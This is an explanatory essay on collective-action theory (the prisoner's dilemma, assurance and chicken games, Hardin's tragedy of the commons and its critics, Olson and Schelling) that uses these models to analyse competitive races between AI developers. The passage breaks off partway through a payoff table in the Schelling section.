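# The tragedy of the commons, collective-action theory and the idea of AI races as multipolar traps

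## How sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. For example, suppose two AI companies each have a new model ready and must choose between testing it for three more months and releasing it now. Longer testing finds dangerous faults, but early release wins customers, mostly from the other company. If both release now, neither gains on the other and the public gets two poorly tested models, so both companies would have preferred that both keep testing. They release anyway because each would do worst if it were still testing while its rival was selling.

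Economists and political scientists have long studied this pattern in fisheries, trade unions and arms races. Writers on AI risk later applied it to AI developers and states, often calling it a "multipolar trap". The term comes from the writer Scott Alexander and describes competition that pushes every competitor to give up something it values, because those who keep it lose. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms said they agreed. But each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, an obstacle that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

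### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It represents each player's preferences with numbers called payoffs, which are higher for outcomes the player prefers more. In the table below, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
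| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation (5, for releasing alone), the reward (3, when both test), the punishment (1, when both release) and the sucker's payoff (0, for testing alone).

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by defecting (here, releasing) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation (here, testing) to mutual defection.

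The outcome in which both developers release is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If one developer switched to testing, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both test is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by releasing instead. "Equilibrium" here means only that an outcome is stable, and a stable outcome can be bad for everyone in it.

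The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether people would reach what is now called the Nash equilibrium. John Nash pointed out that playing a hundred rounds with the same partner is a different game from playing one. Albert Tucker devised the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In it, a prosecutor offers a deal to two suspects in separate cells, and each is better off confessing whatever the other does.

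The argument holds even if the players aren't greedy, because a payoff stands for whatever a player cares about. Two developers who both want only the good of humanity, but who each trust only themselves with the technology, could have the same payoffs.

The argument holds only if both players prefer joint restraint to joint racing. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) do not meet this condition. Unsafe development is each player's best choice whatever the other does, and two unsafe players get 2 each while two safe players get only 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it is not a dilemma because both players do better when both race. A dilemma appears only when the experimenters count the risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe then expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe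 each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so racing is worse for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

The two developers in the first table will test only if something changes their payoffs, which a promise does not do. Even if A had proof that B would test, A would still do better by releasing early, which would bring 5. A fine of more than 2 on early release would make testing the dominant strategy, because releasing alone would then bring less than 3 and releasing together would bring less than 0. Solving the prisoner's dilemma therefore requires enforcement, which means that somebody must be able to detect the early release and collect the fine.

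### Two other games with the same choices

Now suppose that a badly tested model can cause an accident that hurts both companies, whichever of them released it, and that the expected harm to each is 3 whether one or both release such a model. Each company's payoff then falls by 3 in every outcome except joint testing. The middle column of the next table, which lists one developer's payoffs in three games, shows the result.

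| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases, the rival tests | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Both test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both release | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| It tests, the rival releases | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Nash equilibria | Both release | Both test, or both release | One tests, the other releases |

In the middle column, a developer whose rival tests now does better by testing too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If the rival releases, the harm will happen anyway, and releasing is still the better reply, at −2 against −3. Mutual testing and mutual release are both stable, and both players prefer mutual testing. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the others will. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could leave to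 catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms complained that social philosophers had given this game far less attention than the prisoner's dilemma and argued that it should be a focal point.

Here each developer lacks confidence that its rival will test, and how much confidence it needs depends on the shared harm, *h*. Compared with releasing, testing leaves a developer *h* − 2 better off if the rival also tests and 1 worse off if the rival releases. Testing is therefore the better choice when the chance that the rival will test is greater than 1/(*h* − 1). That threshold is two thirds for a harm of 2.5, one half for a harm of 3 and one tenth for a harm of 11.

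So an assurance game can still end badly. A player who has no idea what the other will do might treat both possibilities as equally likely. For any harm between 2 and 3, two such players would release, even though each would have tested if sure that the other would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers the more cautious rule of picking the choice whose worst outcome is least bad, which leads to defection in every assurance game. That rule suits contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An assurance game is not such a contest, but a military planner might still use the rule.

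Inspection helps here in a way that it doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma. If each developer can see that the other is still testing, neither has a reason to stop, so in principle fines are unnecessary.

The third column uses a different assumption about the accident. Suppose one early release lowers each company's payoff by 1, while two together lower it by 3. Each developer then wants to do the opposite of its rival. If the rival tests, releasing early brings 4 instead of 3. If the rival releases early, testing brings −1 instead of −2. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Social Dilemmas* gives a gentler example, in which busy parents would each like somebody else to bring the refreshments to a school party, but would bring everything themselves rather than let the party fail.

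In chicken, the players need a way to settle who yields, such as taking turns or accepting a referee's ruling. This prevents the crash but doesn't deliver the best result, since developers who took turns would average 1.5 each, half of what they would get by both testing. Chicken also rewards the wrong kind of reputation. A developer gains by convincing its rival that it will not hold back, because the rival's best reply is then to give way, whereas in an assurance game it gains by convincing the rival that it will hold back.

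One game can also turn into another by accident. If a regulator in the original prisoner's dilemma set the fine for early release at 1.5, which is too low, releasing alone would bring 3.5 and releasing together would bring −0.5, while the payoffs for testing would stay at 3 and 0. The fine would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, which is still a problem.

### What the players share

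Besides the games, which describe choices, a second set of terms describes the thing at stake. These terms depend on whether anyone can keep other people from using it and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use does not leave less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: national defence |
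| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a theatre with seats to spare |

The economist Paul Samuelson distinguished private goods from public goods in 1954. In 1977, the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources as a separate category. They also treated both underlying questions, whether people can be kept from using a good and whether one person's use leaves less for others, as matters of degree.

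Public goods and common-pool resources both invite free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without doing one's share to provide or maintain it. People are tempted not to contribute to a public good because they will enjoy it anyway. With a common-pool resource, the temptation is to take too much, and users who hold back leave more for those who don't. When one fishing boat stays in harbour, for example, the fishing improves for every boat that goes out. The reward for taking more can therefore grow as more users hold back.

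Safety from an AI catastrophe is mostly a public good, because a company that pays for careful testing also protects competitors that pay nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of control over a very powerful AI system as a public cost because it would threaten both the developer and its rival.

A good's category can change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that whether people can be excluded from a good depends on the technology and institutions of the day. A television broadcast, for example, stops being a public good once someone invents a way to scramble the signal and sell decoders.

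Rules matter as much as the physical character of the resource. An open-access resource has no owner and no rules, and anyone may use it, like the pasture "open to all" in Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. In a governed commons, a defined group holds the resource in common and uses it under rules.

### Which game an AI race resembles

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it, in effect, as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that view in order to attack it. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. Then they cut joint racing to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more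 likely, and racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get the lasting dominance it hopes for. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both yield 3, but if the rival races, racing still yields 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, which makes this what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a weak prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that catastrophe may be worse than their numbers allow. They also propose verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing, and enforcement, which changes the payoffs. With the payoffs in their table, the case for restraint depends heavily on those two proposals.

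Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the AI race a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They start from their opponents' premise that a superintelligent system could defeat any army on earth. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it, so informed states would race only if they believed that others would.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In their basic model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The payoff is *A* for finishing first and *B* for finishing second. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. If either country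 speeds up, each bears an expected loss *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game when it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 12 and an assurance game when *c* is above 12.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, draws the line elsewhere. In its model, cooperation means that nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent; if disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, though it does matter in the RAND model, where somebody always comes second. The results differ partly because cooperation means a slower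 race in the RAND model and no race in the post's. The weights are also open to dispute. One commenter on the post objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever, which would make winning a very large prize.

Rivals may also be unequal. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe while the state behind keeps racing, hoping to overtake it. This resembles the outcome of chicken in which one player yields, except that the gap between the states determines which one does. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms and find that the equilibria depend on the level of danger. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is moderate, both racing and a paced strategy are equilibria, and when it is high, racing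 is no longer an equilibrium.

All of these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, and the players act on their beliefs about them. Two companies in one city may also be playing a different game from two governments that distrust each other. The remaining questions are which of these situations a given AI race most resembles, and what that implies about whether the rivals, or anyone else, can govern it.

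## Hardin's 1968 essay: the argument, its correction and its politics

Garrett Hardin (1915–2003), an American biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science* in December 1968. Its title has since become the usual name for the overuse of shared resources. By 2021 the essay had more than 46,000 citations on Google Scholar (Karpoff, 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*). Its subject is human population growth, though readers remember it for a short passage about cattle on a pasture.

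### The herder's sum

Hardin imagined a pasture "open to all", where a herder is deciding whether to add one more animal. The herder keeps all the money from selling it, a gain that Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but everyone who uses the pasture shares that harm, so the herder bears only a fraction of −1. Because the gain is bigger than the loss, the herder adds the animal. Every other herder reasons the same way, and the herds grow until the pasture is ruined.

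Taken literally, Hardin's numbers don't produce a tragedy, because if one more animal is worth 1 and does damage of 1, the herders as a group roughly break even. For a tragedy, the damage has to be greater than the gain. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal worth 1 to its owner does damage of 4, spread evenly among them. The herders then face a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. If one of them adds an animal, its owner gains 1, loses 0.4 and comes out 0.6 ahead, while the other nine lose 0.4 each. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1, loses 4 and ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had.

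Hardin also concluded that each herder must add animals "without limit", which doesn't follow. As the pasture fills up, each further animal does more damage. Once that damage passes 10, the owner's tenth of it is more than the 1 gained from the animal, so even a selfish herder stops adding animals. The pasture may be in a bad state by then, but it won't necessarily be bare.

The argument also depends on the pasture having no rules. A fine of more than 0.6 for each extra animal would make adding one a losing choice. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, point out that Hardin assumed that people could not communicate and find ways to cooperate. Herders who can talk can agree on a fine and on who will collect it. The pasture is also open to anyone, so an eleventh herder could turn up and graze the grass that the first ten had agreed to spare. The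 National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) identifies two more assumptions, that people are narrowly self-interested and that they deal with one another only once. The second is usually untrue, because real herders tend to meet again the next spring.

### Lloyd's pasture and Gordon's fishery

Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an economist who lectured on population at Oxford in 1833. In a passage reprinted in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, Lloyd argued that a farmer gains nothing by adding cattle to his own field once it is full, because the new animals eat what the old ones would have eaten. On a common, most of what the new animals eat comes at the expense of other people's cattle. Lloyd's conclusion was milder than Hardin's, because he thought that a common also has a "point of saturation", beyond which no prudent person adds cattle, although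 it differs from that of a private field.

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the economist H. Scott Gordon used fisheries to argue that most of what people call overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means the value of the catch minus the full cost of catching it. Somebody who owned a fishing ground would protect that surplus, but where anyone may fish, it attracts more boats until none of it is left.

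For example, suppose that when *N* boats are at sea, each boat's daily catch is worth 100 − *N*, and that a boat costs 40 a day to run. The total daily surplus is then *N*(60 − *N*), which peaks at 900 with 30 boats. A single owner would stop there. But the owner of a thirty-first boat would still earn 29 a day, even though the boat costs the other thirty 1 each. Under open access, boats keep arriving until there are 60, each catching just enough to cover its costs.

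| Who may fish | Boats at sea | Total daily surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 30 | 900 |
| Two owners | 40 | 800 |
| Five owners | 50 | 500 |
| Anyone | 60 | 0 |

In the middle rows, each owner sends out the most profitable number of boats given what the others are doing. Two owners who never cooperate waste a ninth of the possible surplus, and five waste almost half. So it matters a great deal whether newcomers can enter, just as it would matter whether an AI race has two entrants or is open to any company with enough money.

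The example also shows that an open fishery can be worthless to the people who work it even if the fish don't run out. Karpoff treats this as a basic difference between Hardin, who worried about physical exhaustion, and the economists, who were measuring lost value. Karpoff also thinks Hardin got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed individual freedom in a world of limited capacity, while Gordon blamed the lack of any right to keep others out.

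Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin didn't mention Gordon or the economist Anthony Scott, who extended Gordon's model in 1955. Others had seen the problem before Gordon. Karpoff found a clear statement of it in a 1919 report on Alaska by two US government fisheries biologists. They wrote that if a canner left some fish to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" the fish he had spared. They suggested leasing out fishing rights.

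### An essay about population

The essay began as Hardin's address as retiring president of the Pacific division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that he had first assumed, like Adam Smith, that people's self-interested decisions would add up to the best result for everyone. He wrote six failed drafts before deciding that Lloyd was nearer the truth.

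In the essay, the earth is the pasture and a child is the extra animal. Parents enjoy having the child, while everybody shares the burden of the food and space it uses and the pollution it adds. Hardin therefore called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and rejected the United Nations' position that families should decide their own size. The analogy is loose, since parents bear much of the burden of a child themselves, while herders in the story bear almost none of the burden of an extra cow.

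Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would work either. People who respond to them have fewer children than people who ignore them. If children tend to take after their parents, whether through genes or upbringing, each generation will contain fewer people who would respond. He had used similar reasoning in a 1960 paper on competition between species. If two species live in the same way in the same place and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. He extended this to business and predicted that unrestrained competition would end in monopoly. The economist Gordon Tullock replied that one type of firm might replace another without any single firm taking over. Scott Alexander's multipolar traps depend on the same kind of selection.

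Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", a phrase he added after reading the draft to family and friends on the way to the meeting. He later explained it using the example of bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but doesn't want anyone else to, so most people support laws that stop everybody. Mutual coercion works like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, and it fairly describes what ten herders or two AI companies would need. It is much harder to apply to births, and Hardin didn't explain how most of the world's people could agree on a limit or who would enforce it.

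### Commons that had rules

Economists had been using "common property" to mean something that anyone could take. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that this was a contradiction, because property always involves a right to exclude somebody. In law, common property belongs to co-owners who have equal rights to use it, and outsiders have no such right. Roman law distinguished common property (*res communes*) from things that nobody owns (*res nullius*), such as fish on the high seas. Hardin's pasture fits the second category, because nobody had the right to exclude others from it.

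Villages in historical Europe regulated their commons, unlike the pasture in Hardin's essay, which was open to all. They fixed the opening and closing dates of the grazing season according to how much grass there was, and allowed grazing only by day. Owners could keep only as many animals as they could feed from their own supplies at night and through the off-season. Where that wasn't enough to prevent overgrazing, the users set quotas, a practice the English called stinting. A household might have the right to graze one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese.

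Buck (1985), in *No Tragedy on the Commons*, makes the same point about medieval England, where only people who had inherited or received the right could use a common. The two accounts differ on why the commons declined. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop say overgrazing was not a cause of enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private land. They point to the profits lords could make from wool and to new farming methods that broke up the old open fields. Buck cites land reform and the industrial revolution, but also widespread abuse of the rules. If Buck is right, having rules did not protect a common once its users stopped following them.

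Private ownership sometimes did worse than common ownership. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, some villages divided their common forests among the households. Most of the private woodlots were too small to manage well, and they deteriorated until governments intervened. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that the forests left undivided became some of the best examples of progressive forestry.

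These cases refute the claim that sharing a resource always ruins it, but they don't show how often sharing succeeds, since a commons that collapsed early leaves fewer records than one that lasted for centuries. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also describe hunting societies that had long lived within their resources but overused them once they could sell the surplus or had to pay taxes in cash. Rules that have worked well can fail when the resource they protect suddenly becomes more valuable. In later field studies, Elinor Ostrom looked more systematically at when users manage to govern a resource themselves.

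### Hardin's correction

Hardin eventually accepted the main objection. In 1991 he published a chapter called "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons", and he reused the title for a short article in 1994. In *Science* in 1998, he wrote that, to judge from the critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves.

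Adding the word "unmanaged" was a large concession, though Hardin presented it as a missing adjective. In 1968 he had written that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". His revised claim was that a commons fails if nobody manages it, and that whether a managed one succeeds depends on the details. He still considered only two kinds of management, which he called socialism and "the privatism of free enterprise". A village that sets its own grazing quotas doesn't fit easily into either category. He also still believed that population growth was behind every necessary loss of freedom.

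Even the corrected version goes too far, because Hardin still called ruin inevitable in an unmanaged commons. In Gordon's model, an unmanaged fishery can stabilize at a point where it makes no profit. People can also start managing a resource that nobody managed before. As Karpoff recounts, the economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that exclusive rights tend to develop when going without them costs more than setting them up and enforcing them.

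Hardin's argument survives as a conditional claim. If anyone may use a scarce resource, no rule limits what they take, and each user looks only to personal gain, they will take too much. Elinor Ostrom agreed with this much. In a passage that Frischmann and colleagues quote, she wrote that people who decide independently and anonymously and focus on immediate payoffs tend to overharvest open-access resources.

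One user's restraint still will not save such a resource. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that individuals therefore have no duty to make voluntary cuts, since there is no reasonable expectation that these will succeed, and that their duty is to support a collective agreement that reduces everyone's use. An AI company could use the same argument to justify promoting a joint limit on dangerous development instead of pausing alone. The argument would be good in a prisoner's dilemma but is weaker in an assurance game, where a pause that rivals can see may persuade them to pause too.

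An AI race could be worse than the pasture in one respect. Hardin (1974) claimed in *Living on a lifeboat* that a single person who fails to hold back is enough to ruin a system of voluntary restraint. One greedy herder among ten does only a tenth of the possible damage, so the claim isn't true of the pasture, but it could be true of a technology with which one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everybody.

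### Lifeboats, immigration and heredity

The 1974 article was mainly about whether rich countries should admit immigrants and send food to poor ones. Hardin compared each rich nation to a lifeboat. Fifty people sit in a boat with room for sixty, and a hundred others are swimming around it. If the fifty take everyone in, the boat sinks. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin recommended taking nobody. He granted that this was unjust, and said that anyone who felt guilty about it could give up their place.

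He then added population growth. The United States had 210 million people and at its current growth rate would double that number in 87 years. Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Venezuela together had the same number of people, but their population was doubling every 21 years. After 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3,540 million of the others, so an agreement to share according to need would require each American to share with more than eight people. He argued that a world food bank would make matters worse. In his account, a crop failure without aid cuts a country's population back to what its land can support, largely through deaths from hunger. With aid, the population keeps growing until the whole system collapses.

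Hardin acknowledged that these trends might change, but thought they could just as well change for the worse. He dismissed the hope that birth rates would fall as countries grew richer. Birth rates have since fallen steeply in most of the world, and in Colombia and Thailand they are now too low to keep the population from eventually shrinking.

Hardin called a generous immigration policy "suicidal" and described it as one more case of the tragedy of the commons. *Lifeboat Ethics* (Hardin 1974), a popular version of the article, carried the subtitle "The Case Against Helping the Poor". In the 1968 essay, the herders were supposed to agree on limits that would bind all of them, whereas the people in the lifeboat impose a limit on swimmers who have no say in it. The lifeboat argument also requires premises that don't follow from the arithmetic of the commons, among them that a country has a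 fixed capacity like a boat's and that its people owe nothing to those outside.

Heredity and ethnicity also recur in his work. His case against appeals to conscience is about which kinds of people will leave more descendants, a central concern of eugenics, the movement to improve populations by influencing who has children. In the lifeboat article, he warns that the future will be even worse if population growth slows faster in "the ethnic group presently inside the lifeboat" than among those outside. Frischmann and colleagues record that in 1994 Hardin and 51 others signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that discussed average differences in IQ between racial and ethnic groups.

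The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation that monitors extremist groups, has published a profile of Hardin. The Avarna Group's *Garrett Hardin*, which introduces the profile, calls him both an "anti-immigrant extremist" and a prominent ecologist. In 2001 *The Social Contract*, a journal founded by John Tanton, republished the lifeboat article. The Center describes Tanton as a white nationalist who built the modern hard-line anti-immigration movement almost single-handedly.

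### Whether to keep using the essay

Some critics reject Hardin's work as a whole. In his own time, the radical magazine Science for the People attacked "Hardinism" as a "pernicious political doctrine" based on scientifically wrong ecology. Angus (2008) complains that most economists and development planners treat the essay as proof that community ownership leads to disaster. On this view, Hardin's mistakes and his politics are connected. If people who share a resource can't govern themselves, somebody else has to control them or take the resource away, and Hardin reached that conclusion without studying any commons in detail.

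Others use Hardin's model without accepting his conclusions. Johnson uses it to argue for collective agreements. Karpoff calls the population argument a "screed" that people now largely ignore, and objects to the essay because its economics is worse than Gordon's. Hardin's politics don't make the herder's calculation wrong, and he wasn't the first to make it. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop found the essay's main error by looking at how commons worked, without needing to discuss Hardin's views on immigration.

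Hardin's politics bear on how far to trust his judgment about where the model applies. He saw a commons in fisheries and polluted air, where the description fits fairly well, but also in food aid and immigration, where it relies heavily on other premises. Later writers have also been careless. *The Tragedy of the 'Tragedy of the Commons'* argues that people typically cite Hardin for his phrase, which suggests a looming catastrophe, and then attach it to whatever solution they already favour. Frischmann and colleagues found that one set of economists credited him with documenting overexploitation, though he had given only a few examples.

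So the essay is poor evidence about what happens when people share a resource, and citing it does not establish that AI developers are in the herders' position. Anyone who needs only the argument about incentives can find a more exact version in Gordon, without Hardin's lifeboat ethics.

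## Group size and partial cooperation: Olson and Schelling

A herder who adds an animal bears a tenth of the damage if ten herders share the pasture, and a hundredth if a hundred do. This suggests that the larger a group is, the worse it will be at looking after its common interests. The American economist Mancur Olson reached that conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), three years before Hardin's essay.

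Olson attacked the assumption, common among political scientists and Marxists, that people with a shared interest will act on it much as a single person would. Firms in a competitive industry all want a higher price, yet each gains by selling more, and together they push the price down. They would all gain from a tariff too, but each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Olson pointed out that even with patriotism, no major state in modern history had been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, which is why states tax.

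### When one member will pay for everyone

Some groups get what they want without compulsion, and Olson gave a rule for when to expect this. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's total benefit *V* gains *FV*. That member comes out ahead even after paying the whole cost *C* if *FV* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

Suppose a group of AI companies would gain 100 in total from a set of tests for dangerous faults, and the tests cost 20 to develop, so *C*/*V* is 20 per cent. With three equal companies, each receives a third of the benefit, and any one of them could pay for the tests alone and still be about 13 better off. With ten equal companies, each receives only 10, and none will pay 20 to get it.

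Even the three companies may have to wait for their tests, because each does best if one of the others pays. This makes the situation a game of chicken. Olson acknowledged in a footnote that every member of a group might refuse to pay in the mistaken belief that somebody else would, but he doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever.

The three companies will also buy too few tests. Suppose a second set of tests would be worth 50 to the group and a third set 30, and each would cost another 20. Each set is worth more to the group than it costs, so the companies ought to have all three. But a company acting alone gets only a third of the value, so it will buy the first set, which is worth 33 to it, and stop before the second, which is worth only 17.

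Inequality makes it more likely that somebody will pay. If one of the ten companies instead receives 46 of the 100 and the other nine receive 6 each, the large company will pay the 20 by itself, and the others will get their 6 for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added that he meant no moral judgement. The large company can't easily bargain the others into contributing, because withholding the tests would hurt it most. Olson thought this could help explain why large countries seemed to pay more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. In AI, the company with the most to lose from an accident would pay for much of the safety research, and its smaller rivals would use the results.

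### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying the whole cost, as in the group of three equal companies or the unequal group of ten. In an intermediate group, no member would gain by doing so, but there are few enough members to notice whether each of the others contributes. If one stops paying, costs rise visibly for the rest, who may stop too. A member who foresees this may or may not keep paying. Olson thought that theory could not settle whether members would keep paying, but that such a group would get nothing without some coordination.

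In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Nobody reacts when it stops, so a self-interested member gives nothing. Such a group needs what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person has contributed. A wage rise won by a union may go to every worker in the trade, including those who never joined, so it gives none of them a reason to join. Compulsory membership gives them one, and Olson argued that most unions could not survive without some form of it. Large lobbies that can't compel anyone have to offer their members something besides lobbying, and in his account their political influence is a by-product of providing those other benefits.

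How much members notice about each other's contributions depends partly on what they arrange to find out. Olson conceded that a group could publicise who had contributed and who hadn't, though he gave the point little attention. Such disclosure matters a good deal for AI developers, who are few but can train a model without telling anyone.

### The dispute over size

Olson summarised his argument as "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". His own evidence was thin. He cited John James's study of a large bank, where subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This difference may show only that organisations prefer to hand decisions to small committees.

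The example of the tests is also weak because it divides a fixed benefit of 100 among more and more companies. Suppose instead that the tests are worth 33 to every company that uses them, however many there are. Each company would still pay 20 to get 33, so a group of ten would be just as privileged as a group of three.

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) built their criticism on this point. They argued that a larger group makes collective action harder when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. A university department with ten times as many members needs about ten times as many shared computer terminals, so a professor who buys one gets a tenth of the improvement that a professor in the smaller department would. A network connection, by contrast, costs the same however many people use it. If one user in a hundred is willing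 and able to pay for the connection alone, a site with 10 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a site with 100 has a little over a 60 per cent chance, and a site with 1,000 almost certainly includes one.

A larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users who would give $5 each on average. If every user would give the same amount, 25 must contribute to buy the package. If some would give much more than the average, the 15 most generous users can cover the cost in a group of 100. In a group of 10,000, the 7 most generous can cover it, because a larger group contains more unusually generous people.

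Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, examined the case most favorable to Olson's argument, in which the winners must divide the prize among themselves. In their model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Doubling a group's size halves what each member stands to win. If the cost rises with the square of effort, members halve their effort, so the group's total stays the same. If the cost rises more steeply, members reduce their effort by less than half, and the larger group is more likely to win.

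Olson's result is guaranteed in this model only if each hour of effort is as hard to give as the one before and the prize is wholly divisible. That combination is unusual, because a volunteer usually finds the tenth hour in a week harder to spare than the first. But even when the larger group wins more often, its members each end up with less if the prize is wholly divisible.

Field and laboratory results don't show a simple decline in cooperation with group size either. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, Agrawal and Goyal studied 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guarded community forests, and found that medium-sized villages provided much better monitoring than small or large ones. In experiments by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018), groups of up to 100 people provided a public good much as small groups did.

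Olson was still right that a shared interest doesn't by itself lead people to act on it. Oliver and Marwell agreed with him that collective action almost never consists of tiny contributions from thousands of isolated people. They thought it usually comes from a few people who know one another and have a large stake and ample resources. On this view, group size is only a rough guide to how much each member stands to gain and how easily the members can organise, so it adds little when those things can be found out directly.

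### Schelling and the smallest useful coalition

Olson thanked the economist Thomas Schelling as his most helpful critic. Schelling later studied how many cooperators are enough when nobody will act alone and some will never join, a question that Olson's rule leaves open.

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with Teddy Green, an ice hockey player who suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick. Other players went on playing without helmets. One told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

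Schelling called such situations binary choices with externalities. The choice is binary because a player either wears a helmet or doesn't, and it has an externality because it affects other people. He began with the simplest case, in which everyone has the same payoffs and only the number of people making each choice matters. A graph of this case needs only two lines, which show the payoffs from cooperating and from defecting, plotted against the number of cooperators. Schelling also used this kind of graph in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, and Carling (1987) wrote an article about it, *The Schelling Diagram*.

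In a simple example, five AI developers can each cooperate by testing their new model for three more months. Testing subtracts 7 from a developer's payoff, and the resulting reduction in danger adds 2 to the payoff of each of the five, including the one that tests. If *m* developers cooperate, a defector gets 2*m* and a cooperator gets 2*m* − 7.

| Number cooperating (*m*) | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
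|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 2 |
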